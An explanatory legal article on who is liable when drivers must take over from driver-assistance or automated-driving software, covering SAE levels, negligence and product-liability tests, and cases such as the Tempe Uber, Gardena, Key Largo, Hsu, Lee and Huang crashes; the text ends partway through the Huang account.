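# Who is liable when a distracted driver must take over from driver-assistance software in the last seconds before a crash

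## What the driver must do, and the legal tests that divide the blame

Many cars now on sale can steer, brake and accelerate for themselves, but in nearly all of them the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the software's mistakes. Some drivers look at a phone or reach for something on the floor, and look up with only a second or two left before a crash. An injured person may then claim compensation from the driver, for not watching the road, or from the manufacturer, for a defective car or defective warnings, and often claims from both. Liability is the legal duty to pay that compensation.

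In the United States, courts decide most of these claims under ordinary negligence and product liability law, which judges developed long before lane-keeping software existed. The rules vary from state to state, and Britain and Germany have passed legislation for some automated cars. Everywhere, though, liability depends heavily on what kind of system the car had.

### Who watches the road

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The level depends on whether the driver steers and controls speed, whether the driver must supervise, and who takes over when something stops working. It doesn't depend on how capable the software is, so a system that drives very well is still Level 2 if a human has to supervise it.

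At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed, but the driver remains "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This supervising driver must watch for hazards and step in without waiting for a prompt.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions. The person in the driver's seat then has no obligation to monitor the road or supervise the system, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' trade association. But that person, whom SAE calls the "fallback-ready user", must stay available to resume driving if the car issues a takeover request. According to the SAE role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this user must respond to a request "in a timely manner" and react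 to failures in the vehicle itself that affect the driving. "Timely" is not defined in seconds, and how many seconds a person needs is disputed.

Whether an act breaches the driver's duty can therefore depend on the car's level of automation. A driver who reads a phone message at 50 km/h in a motorway jam is failing at the task in a Level 2 car, but is doing nothing wrong in a Level 3 car, as far as the system's design goes.

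Few people have ever owned a Level 3 car. BMW's version, introduced in 2024, had a narrow operational design domain (the roads and conditions a system is designed for): it worked only on motorways and only up to 60 km/h. BMW planned to drop it in spring 2026 (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026), and its head of research and development said that March that demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026). Mercedes-Benz had by then withdrawn Drive Pilot, the only Level 3 system on personal cars in the United States (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). It put a supervised system in the new S-Class instead, though its engineers are working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (WardsAuto). Meanwhile, General Motors will introduce its eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac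 Escalade IQ (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026), and Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei, China, and aims to begin deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026).

For now, the driver is nearly always a supervising driver, and very often the car is a Tesla. For years Tesla's standard package was Autopilot, which combined lane-centering, called Autosteer, with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car ahead. On January 22, 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer in new cars in the United States and Canada, CBT News reported. Adaptive cruise control is still included, but a buyer who wants the car to steer must now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*. Existing owners keep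 what they bought, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot*, so crashes and lawsuits involving Autopilot will continue for a long time.

FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name. Tesla's manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, states, "You are driving Model S at all times." Tesla requires drivers to be fully attentive and forbids them from using handheld devices. A cabin camera provides driver monitoring, meaning sensors and alerts meant to detect whether the driver is paying attention. A driver who ignores several warnings loses access to the system for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout, and five strikeouts lead to a week's suspension. The version of the manual page for the 2012–2020 Model S also requires the driver to keep both hands on the wheel.

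Tesla meant Autopilot's Autosteer feature for multi-lane roads with clear markings, but it offers FSD for any type of road, including city streets. A plaintiff could complain that Tesla let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, but that complaint is harder to make about FSD. A plaintiff in an FSD case will have to say more about how the software performed and how closely the car monitored the driver. Tesla now aims to let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the small zones of its Robotaxi service (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

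### Silent failure, takeover request, override

Accounts of these crashes often fail to distinguish events that have different legal consequences. One is a silent failure, in which the system stays on, does the wrong thing and gives no alert. Tesla acknowledges in the FSD manual that in rare cases the car may not slow or stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light, and it tells drivers never to predict from experience when the car will stop.

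The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that drivers become worse supervisors as the software improves. If a car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs, hardly anyone will be ready to brake at the thousandth. The essay concludes that a manufacturer who relies on supervision needs good reason to believe people can do it. The manufacturer's answer is that it plainly told the owner not to rely on the system. Both points can be true, which is a large part of why these cases reach juries.

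A takeover request is different, because it means the car has detected that it cannot continue. In a Tesla, a chime sounds and the display reads "Take over immediately". At Level 3, the human's duty to drive resumes with this request. At Level 2, the driver had that duty all along, but the request is still useful evidence of when the car detected trouble and how much time was left. FSD can also switch itself off for reasons unrelated to its assessment of the driver, such as an obscured camera or the activation of the automatic emergency brakes. If the brakes triggered the shutoff, a log would show the software disengaged at impact, although it had been driving until the emergency began.

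In an override, the driver instead does something that suspends part or all of the system's control. Pressing the brake or turning the wheel cancels FSD, but a light press on the accelerator does not, and Tesla suggests using it when the car hesitates. A driver pressing the accelerator may therefore control the speed while the software still steers, and may not realize how little automatic braking remains.

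The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash near Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot and overrode the cruise control by pressing the accelerator until the car reached 62 mph, above the 45 mph limit that the cruise control imposed on that road. The car displayed a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake. About 66 seconds later, while McGee was feeling on the floor for a dropped phone, the car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon. The car's sensors had detected the sign and the SUV, but no audible warning sounded. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact. The two sides disagreed about which of the car's functions still worked after the override.

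### The claim against the driver

The usual claim against a driver is negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonably careful person would take in the same circumstances. The injured person has to prove that the driver owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the injury. Every driver owes that duty to other people on the road, and switching on a Level 2 system does not pass it to anyone else. In the Key Largo case, neither side disputed SAE's guidance that the driver must brake, accelerate and steer as if the system were off.

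The standard is objective, so jurors compare the driver's conduct with that of a careful motorist, even if the driver sincerely believed the car would stop. Negligence is therefore fairly easy to prove against a supervising driver who was looking at a phone. With Level 3, the claimant would have to prove some other fault, perhaps that the driver was asleep or ignored a takeover request.

American courts have an old rule, the sudden-emergency doctrine (also called imminent peril), for people who choose badly in a crisis, such as a driver who looks up with a second to react and swerves the wrong way. California's version is in the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 452. Sudden Emergency* (2025). Defendants are not negligent if they prove that a sudden and unexpected emergency put someone in actual or apparent danger of immediate injury, that they did not cause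 it, and that they acted as a reasonably careful person would have acted in similar circumstances. This holds even if another course later turns out to have been safer.

The rule protected a truck driver in *Shiver v. Laramee*, a 2018 California appeal. According to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson, three cars entered the freeway ahead of the truck and the first came to a sudden stop. The other two avoided a collision. The truck slowed but could not stop in time, and a car in the next lane blocked the only way around. The trial judge ruled for the truck driver without a trial, and the appeals court agreed. Justice Yegan, who wrote the opinion, presented it as a rare case.

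A distracted driver is in a much weaker position than that trucker. California courts refuse the doctrine to anyone whose negligence "causes or contributes to the creation of the perilous situation", and a driver who was looking at the floor instead of supervising will usually have contributed. The driver could argue that inattention did nothing to create the danger if the software suddenly steered into a barrier and an attentive driver would have had no better chance than a distracted one. Proving that would require the car's data for each fraction of a second.

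Foreseeability is another obstacle to the emergency instruction. The UNC School of Government's *Contributory Negligence*, a set of notes for North Carolina judges, lists cases in which the instruction was improper, including one where a motorist on a rainy day should have seen the puddles. Missed stop signs seem similarly foreseeable when the manufacturer has told the owner in writing to expect them. The Judicial Council also directs California judges not to give the instruction unless the person had at least two courses of action open after noticing the danger. Someone who looks up half a second before impact may have had none. In that case, the driver made no emergency choice that the doctrine could excuse, and the question is again why the driver was looking away.

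A Level 3 user could use the doctrine with more success, because they were entitled to look away, unless the takeover request came early enough that there was no real emergency. Even then, the doctrine adds less than its name suggests. North Carolina's courts call it "a mere application of the rule of the prudent man", meaning that it requires reasonable care, taking into account the shortage of time.

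### The claim against the manufacturer

The main claim against the manufacturer is strict product liability. The plaintiff must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Most of the argument is over design. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one particular car that departs from its intended design, so an error shared by every car of a model normally counts as a design question. Florida law has two tests for a defective design, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out in the Key Largo case. A plaintiff may use either or both.

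Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. For driver assistance, anything that shapes ordinary buyers' expectations is relevant, including the product's name, its advertising, and the months in which the car made no mistakes. The manufacturer will reply that ordinary buyers also read, or clicked through without reading, a notice that they must pay attention.

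Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and show that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. For Level 2 systems, the likely alternatives are stricter driver monitoring and software that can't be engaged outside its operational design domain, which the Key Largo plaintiffs said Cadillac already had by 2019.

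Both tests cover foreseeable misuse, and driver inattention is highly foreseeable, so a manufacturer cannot end the case just by showing that the driver disobeyed the manual. The Key Largo plaintiffs argued that conduct should relieve a manufacturer of all liability only if it is so "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" that fairness demands it. But foreseeability alone does not make a manufacturer liable. Florida courts have repeatedly said that a manufacturer is not the insurer of every foreseeable accident and need not sell the safest possible design, as long as the design is not unreasonably dangerous.

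The plaintiff must also prove that the defect was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause substantial and foreseeable enough for the law to attach liability to it. In Florida, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defect, and that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in it. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the manufacturer wins. Causation is hard to prove because drivers dropped phones and ran stop signs before cars could steer themselves, and nobody can rerun the journey without the software. But an injury can have several proximate causes, and the defect need not be the main one. A driver's admission of fault therefore does not clear the manufacturer, and in the Key Largo case the judge left the question to a jury.

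A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers in its product, unless they are obvious or the user already knows about them. Much depends on how the danger is described. Everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous, but it is less clear that everyone knows how far a given system can be trusted to brake. A warning must also make the harmful consequences plain. The Florida court treated on-screen messages about keeping one's hands on the wheel as instructions rather than warnings, because they mentioned no risk of injury or death. By that reasoning, "Take over immediately" is also an instruction, while the warnings in Tesla's current manual, which do mention death, are more likely to be adequate. A driver who never read the manual normally loses a claim over its wording, unless the way the manufacturer presented the warning explains why the driver missed it, for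 instance because it was hard to find on a touchscreen.

Finally, misrepresentation covers false statements about what the car can do. To prove negligent misrepresentation, a Florida plaintiff must show that the company should have known the statement was false and meant the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff justifiably did so and was harmed as a result. The test fits a buyer who believed an advertisement but not a pedestrian who never saw one, and the court dismissed the claim in the Key Largo case for that reason. Still, the court considered what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told the public when deciding whether the danger of relying on Autopilot was obvious, and held that it did not matter whether McGee had heard any of it.

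### Splitting the loss

If jurors find that the driver and the manufacturer both caused the crash, they have to divide the loss. Most American states use comparative fault, in which jurors assign each responsible party a percentage of the blame and the injured person's own percentage comes off the award. Under pure comparative fault, an injured person can recover something even when mostly to blame. Under modified comparative fault, the claim fails once that person's share reaches a threshold, set at 50 percent in some states and just above it in others. A few places, including North Carolina, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which almost any fault by the injured person defeats the claim.

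These thresholds seldom affect pedestrians or passengers, who have usually done nothing wrong. They matter when the plaintiff is the distracted driver or the driver's family. If the jurors put most of the blame on the driver, the manufacturer still pays its smaller share under a pure system but pays nothing under a modified one.

For an injured bystander, the more important question is who pays if one defendant cannot. Under joint and several liability, the bystander may collect the whole award from any one defendant, who can then try to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage. A driver's insurance may fall far short of the cost of a death or a lifelong injury, while a car company can pay. A small percentage against the manufacturer may therefore be worth a great deal to the victim under joint and several liability, but much less under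 several liability.

A driver often settles before trial and is absent when the jury hears the case. In *Myhaver v. Knutson*, an Arizona collision case that did not involve automation, one motorist settled and the Myhavers went to trial against the other, with the first still on record as a non-party at fault. Where a state allows this, a manufacturer can argue that most of the blame belongs to a driver who has already settled. Under several liability, each percentage point of fault the jury assigns to that driver reduces what the manufacturer has to pay.

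## Criminal charges against the human: the Uber crash in Tempe and the Tesla crash in Gardena

A civil jury can divide a loss between a driver and a manufacturer, but in two American criminal cases involving driving automation, prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. Rafaela Vasquez was supervising an Uber test car when it killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in Gardena, California, in 2019 when his Tesla ran a red light and killed two people.

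### Tempe, second by second

The Tempe car was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted with experimental software to do all the driving on routes mapped beforehand. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, judged that Uber was aiming for Level 4 automation, in which the car needs no human backup within its set conditions. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, classes the car as Level 3. In practice, Vasquez, the operator, had the duties of a supervising driver, which neither label describes. Because the software was still in development, Uber paid her to watch the road, with her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

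On the night of March 18, 2018, the car was travelling at about 44 mph when Herzberg, who was 49, pushed a bicycle across the road at a spot without a crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Software predicted that she would stay still |
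| 4.2 | Vehicle | Software again predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Software predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, switching several times | Prediction switched between staying still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Software predicted that she would stay still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Software placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
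| 1.2 | Bicycle | Software recognized an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turned the wheel, which switched the software off |

The NTSB gave no total for the reclassifications, but its table lists five, plus about a second in which the software's label for Herzberg kept switching. Each change erased the record of where she had been, so the software could not work out that she was walking steadily toward the car's lane. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

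By the time the software determined that the pedestrian was fully in the car's path, avoiding her required braking harder than the 0.71 g limit Uber had set. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over, but the car gave no signal when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could not prevent the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on, since people in takeover experiments take seconds to respond.

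The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

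An inward-facing camera showed Vasquez looking down toward the bottom of the center console about six seconds before impact and looking up about one second before it. She had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking at that spot, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Streaming records showed a television program playing on her account throughout the trip. Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said instead that she was reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

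The NTSB also worked out that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car was still coming out of a curve when radar first detected her, so even a careful driver might have missed her then. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and from that point she was within a driver's normal field of view. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. It isn't, but the case against Vasquez did not depend on expecting an instant response, because she was already looking away several seconds before the alert.

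### Who faced charges over Herzberg's death

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so the case went to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a letter of March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing program.

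Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The charge carried up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offense was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

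Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, LAist reported. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

### Gardena

The Gardena crash involved a Level 2 car sold to the public. On December 29, 2019, Aziz Riad, who worked for a limousine service, was using Autopilot in a Model S when it left a freeway, ran a red light on a local street at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez, 40, and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, 39, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*.

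Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Both counts alleged gross negligence, and he could have gone to prison for more than seven years. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported for the Associated Press that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in which a motorist was using a partially automated driving system. He pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to no contest, accepting conviction without disputing the charges.

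In June 2023 a judge sentenced the Tesla driver to two years of probation, with a possible four years in state prison if he broke its conditions, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash*. The sentence included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. That December, Fortune (2023) reported that he would also pay $23,000 in restitution.

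The Truth About Cars also reported that a Tesla engineer testified that there was no braking. This counts against Aziz Riad, who should have slowed down after leaving a freeway, but it also raises a question about Autopilot, which kept the car moving at 74 mph on a local street. The widow of one victim blamed both Riad and Tesla and thought probation too lenient, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). Six months after the sentence, Tesla began recalling more than 2 million vehicles to fix a defective system meant to ensure that drivers using Autopilot paid attention. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla over the crash.

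### Why prosecutors charge the human first

To convict in such a case, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant owed a duty, broke it with a culpable state of mind and thereby caused harm or danger. The ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim is not enough. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires criminal negligence, a gross failure to perceive a serious risk. Gross negligence in California likewise means conduct that is far worse than a lapse of attention and creates a high risk of death or serious injury.

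Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, which means the defendant knew of the risk and disregarded it. Vasquez therefore admitted to a more blameworthy state of mind than the original charge required. But endangerment does not require that the defendant caused a death, and she avoided prison by pleading guilty to it.

A supervising driver is fairly easy to prosecute under these rules because the duty is not in dispute. Streaming records can show that the driver chose to look away, and the car's data can show that nobody braked. The software's failure does not clear the driver, because criminal guilt is not divided by percentage. If the driver's conduct was a criminal cause of the death, the company's role can matter only at sentencing, which is when Morrison raised it.

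A company can also commit a crime under American law, but prosecutors generally have to prove it through what particular employees or managers did and knew. At Uber, the decisions that contributed to Herzberg's death were made in different parts of the operation. They included the braking limit, the one-second delay, disabling Volvo's emergency braking and the move to a single operator. Most had a technical or business reason, and it would be hard to find one person who made all of them and understood the combined danger.

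Few written rules applied to Uber's testing. The NTSB found that Arizona set no special conditions for tests with an operator on board, and that switching off the Volvo's emergency braking violated no federal safety standard. Polk gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether these difficulties decided the matter. They would matter much less in a product liability claim, which does not require a guilty mind.

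### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the nearest human when a complex automated system fails, even if that human had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

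One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. In aviation, Elish pointed out, American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying.

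Elish discussed the Tempe crash before anyone had charged Vasquez. After police released the video, news coverage soon focused on the operator, and Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish was writing about public blame, not legal liability, though she thought public perceptions could influence formal decisions about responsibility.

Neither conviction looks like blame for something beyond the driver's control, because both drivers had accepted a duty to watch the road and could have performed it. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, including practice with motorized dummies simulating pedestrians. She had covered the route 73 times in automated mode, and phone use was a dismissal offense at Uber. She had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal, whereas the Three Mile Island operators had misleading instruments. Aziz Riad had accepted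 the duty less formally, as the user of a consumer product, but any driver knows to stop at a red light.

The argument is stronger as a criticism of the job that Uber gave Vasquez. Accepting a duty to watch doesn't make a person able to watch attentively for hours while nothing goes wrong. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that humans are "very poor at this task". Uber had evidence of the problem, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It fired nine and retrained the others. Yet supervisors rarely checked the camera footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber also began removing the second operator, who might have noticed the danger or reminded her to look up.

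The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing causes. Uber settled the family's claim, but only Vasquez received a criminal penalty. She deserved some of it because she chose to look away, but no court considered whether anyone at Uber deserved a share.

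A driver who was watching the road but reacted too slowly would be a much better example of a moral crumple zone, because that driver would have supervised the car as promised and failed only at reacting quickly, which people do badly. The Tempe and Gardena convictions give little support for prosecuting such a driver, since Vasquez was looking away and Aziz Riad's car ran a red light at 74 mph with no braking.

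Claims Journal reported that experts saw the Gardena charges as a warning to drivers not to rely on systems like Autopilot. The threat of prosecution may persuade people to put their phones away, but it can't do much when their attention drifts without their noticing. After the Tempe crash, Uber adopted measures that don't depend on willpower. It went back to two operators per car and installed cameras that alert an operator who has looked away for several seconds.

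Elish also warned that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A driver who looked away and was hurt while supervising a car, for example, might not bring a claim against its manufacturer, even if the claim is valid.

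## When the injured person is the driver or a passenger: the Hsu, Lee and Huang cases

Distracted drivers, their passengers and their families sometimes sue the manufacturer after a crash. A driver who sues has a harder task than a bystander, because the manufacturer can argue that the driver's inattention caused the crash and, if the jury still blames the car, that the inattention should reduce the award. Tesla won two such cases before California juries in 2023, one brought by a driver and the other by a dead driver's passengers and estate. It settled a third in 2024, just before trial.

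### Hsu and the curb

Justine Hsu was using Autopilot on a city street in 2019 when her Model S swerved into a curb. The airbag fractured her jaw, knocked out teeth and damaged nerves in her face, according to the lawsuit quoted in Carrier Management (2023). She sued Tesla in 2020 for more than $3 million.

Tam and Ozurovich (2023), two lawyers who defend product liability claims, summarized Hsu's case in *Autonomous vehicles*. She alleged that Autopilot steered toward ordinary obstacles, had too few cameras and sensors to detect them, and did not stay in its lane. She also accused Tesla of concealing facts about the car and separately blamed the airbag. Tesla replied that she had used Autopilot on city streets although the manual warned against it.

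After a three-week trial, in which three Tesla engineers testified, the jury awarded Hsu nothing. It found that Autopilot had performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, that the airbag had not failed to perform safely, and that Tesla had not made a false statement to her or deliberately withheld facts. Jurors told reporters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself, and that driver distraction was to blame.

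Hsu's lawyer, Donald Slavik, complained that the car had warned her less than a second before the crash, according to CarExpert's *California jury finds against plaintiff in Tesla Autopilot case*. A driver can do little in that time. But Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so Hsu had a duty to steer whether or not the car warned her.

When Hsu asked for a new trial, Judge David Rosen sided with the jury. Rosen (2023) wrote in a tentative ruling, *Hsu v. Tesla*, that the jurors had unanimously found that Autopilot and the airbag met consumers' expectations. Hsu had testified that she knew Tesla's instructions to keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road. She had also contradicted herself about how the car hit the curb.

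The jury saw evidence that Tesla had publicly overstated what Autopilot could do. Rosen thought this did not help Hsu, because she had seen very little of the marketing and hardly relied on it. A driver who bought the car because of those statements would have a better argument, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat such a driver.

### Lee and the question about manufacturing

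Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph in 2019, hit a palm tree and burst into flames. Lee died, and his two passengers, one an eight-year-old boy, were seriously injured. At the trial in Riverside County, the plaintiffs asked for $400 million plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant (Carrier Management, 2023).

Because the passengers had no duty to watch the road, Tesla could not blame them and argued instead that the car had not caused the crash. Its lawyers called the crash "classic human error", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Wins First Jury Trial Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, and said that Lee had drunk alcohol before driving and that there was no proof he had switched Autopilot on. The plaintiffs showed the jury an internal Tesla safety analysis from 2017 that identified an "incorrect steering command" as a defect. Tesla's lawyer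 answered that the analysis covered theoretical problems. Tesla later changed the software so that Autopilot could not make the turn that took Lee's car off the road.

The passengers and Lee's estate had alleged both a design defect and a manufacturing defect, according to the *Plaintiffs' and Cross-Complainant's Trial Brief*. But the jurors had to answer only whether there was "a manufacturing defect in the Autopilot system", according to Fasken's *California jury finds that Tesla's Autopilot feature not responsible for fatal accident* (2023). They answered no on the fourth day of deliberations, by nine votes to three, the smallest majority that can decide a civil case in California.

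If every Model 3 with the same software would have steered the same way, the error would normally count as a design defect. A juror could therefore believe that Autopilot had steered the car off the road and still answer no. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who once worked for a company developing automated cars, said he would have found the question confusing as a juror.

The jury deliberated for four days and three jurors dissented, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* that it had "no trouble" clearing Tesla. The verdict does not settle whether Tesla designed Autopilot badly or whether Autopilot was on.

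### The Soule limit on what drivers may expect

Hsu's lawyers relied on only one of California's two tests for a defective design, the consumer-expectations test. The California Supreme Court had restricted that test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994). Terri Soule's Camaro had collided with another car, and its front wheel had broken loose and crushed the floor against her feet, injuring both ankles. The court held that the trial judge should not have let the jury apply the test, because an ordinary consumer has "no idea" how a car should perform in every foreseeable situation and cannot know how a wheel bracket should behave in a particular collision. The court still upheld her $1.65 million award, because the trial had focused on expert evidence and the mistake had probably made no difference.

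After *Soule*, a California jury may use the consumer-expectations test only when everyday experience of the product is enough to show that its design fell below commonly accepted minimum safety. The court gave extreme examples, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight or loses its steering as it leaves the dealership. In other cases the jury must weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is California's version of the risk-utility test.

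Tesla benefited from this limit again in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). A two-year-old climbed into a Model X with the key inside, put it into gear and drove it into his mother. She sued, relying only on the consumer expectations test. The trial judge told her she might be right that the car was defective, but ended the case because ordinary consumers had no settled expectations about such an event. The California Court of Appeal agreed.

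A driver-assistance crash could arguably fall on either side of the line. A car that suddenly swerves at a curb looks rather like the court's example of steering failure. But Autopilot is a complicated system with many published limitations, and few owners could say how it should behave at every junction. The jury in Hsu's case had to decide this point too. It found that ordinary consumers could form reasonable expectations of Autopilot, and then that Autopilot had met them.

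A driver who had been warned risks that second finding. The test depends on what a hypothetical ordinary consumer would expect, so the plaintiff's own knowledge does not settle it, but Tesla gave every owner the same warnings. Before first using Autosteer, a driver had to accept a notice that the feature did not make the car autonomous and that the driver must be prepared to take over at any time. Jurors may conclude that an ordinary owner expects some steering mistakes. A plaintiff can answer that agreeing to supervise a car is different from expecting it to steer at a barrier. That seems fair, but it did not persuade Hsu's jury.

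A driver who was warned can also argue that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The jury can ask whether closer driver monitoring would have been feasible and worth its cost, given that some owners will ignore any warning. Tam and Ozurovich suggested that this test may favor manufacturers, because a plaintiff may struggle to show that a safer design existed when the car was made. California reduces that difficulty by requiring the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury.

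A plaintiff might still prefer the consumer expectations test because the manufacturer is not allowed to answer that claim with expert evidence about the design's risks and benefits. The test may also appeal to jurors who overestimate what the cars can do. But Hsu and Harcourt both relied on it alone for their design claims, and both lost.

### Huang's last ten seconds

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was driving to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018. His Model X was on Autopilot, with the cruise control set to 75 mph. Ahead, a paved triangle not meant for traffic separated his lane from an exit lane on the left, and a concrete barrier stood at the triangle's far end.

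NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Until about six seconds before impact, the Tesla was following another car at roughly 65 mph. At 5.9 seconds before impact, when the Tesla was 560 feet from the barrier's crash cushion, Autosteer turned it left toward the triangle. By 3.9 seconds, the Tesla was fully inside the triangle and no longer detected a car ahead, so it began to accelerate from 62 mph toward its set speed. It hit the cushion at 71 mph.

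The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, because Tesla had not designed its collision-avoidance systems to detect that kind of object. Huang did not brake or steer either. A strategy game was open in the foreground on his phone, and the phone's data traffic in the last 11 minutes before the crash was consistent with online play. Logs also showed that the game was active during his commute on each of the four previous days. The logs could not show whether he was holding the phone when he crashed.

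Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes. In that time the car had twice displayed an alert because it detected no hands on the wheel, and once followed it with an audible warning. The final swerve triggered no alert. On that kind of road, behind another car, Autosteer waited three minutes after it last detected the driver's hands before showing its first alert, and it had detected no hands for only the last six seconds. After the crash, Tesla changed the software to give such alerts sooner.

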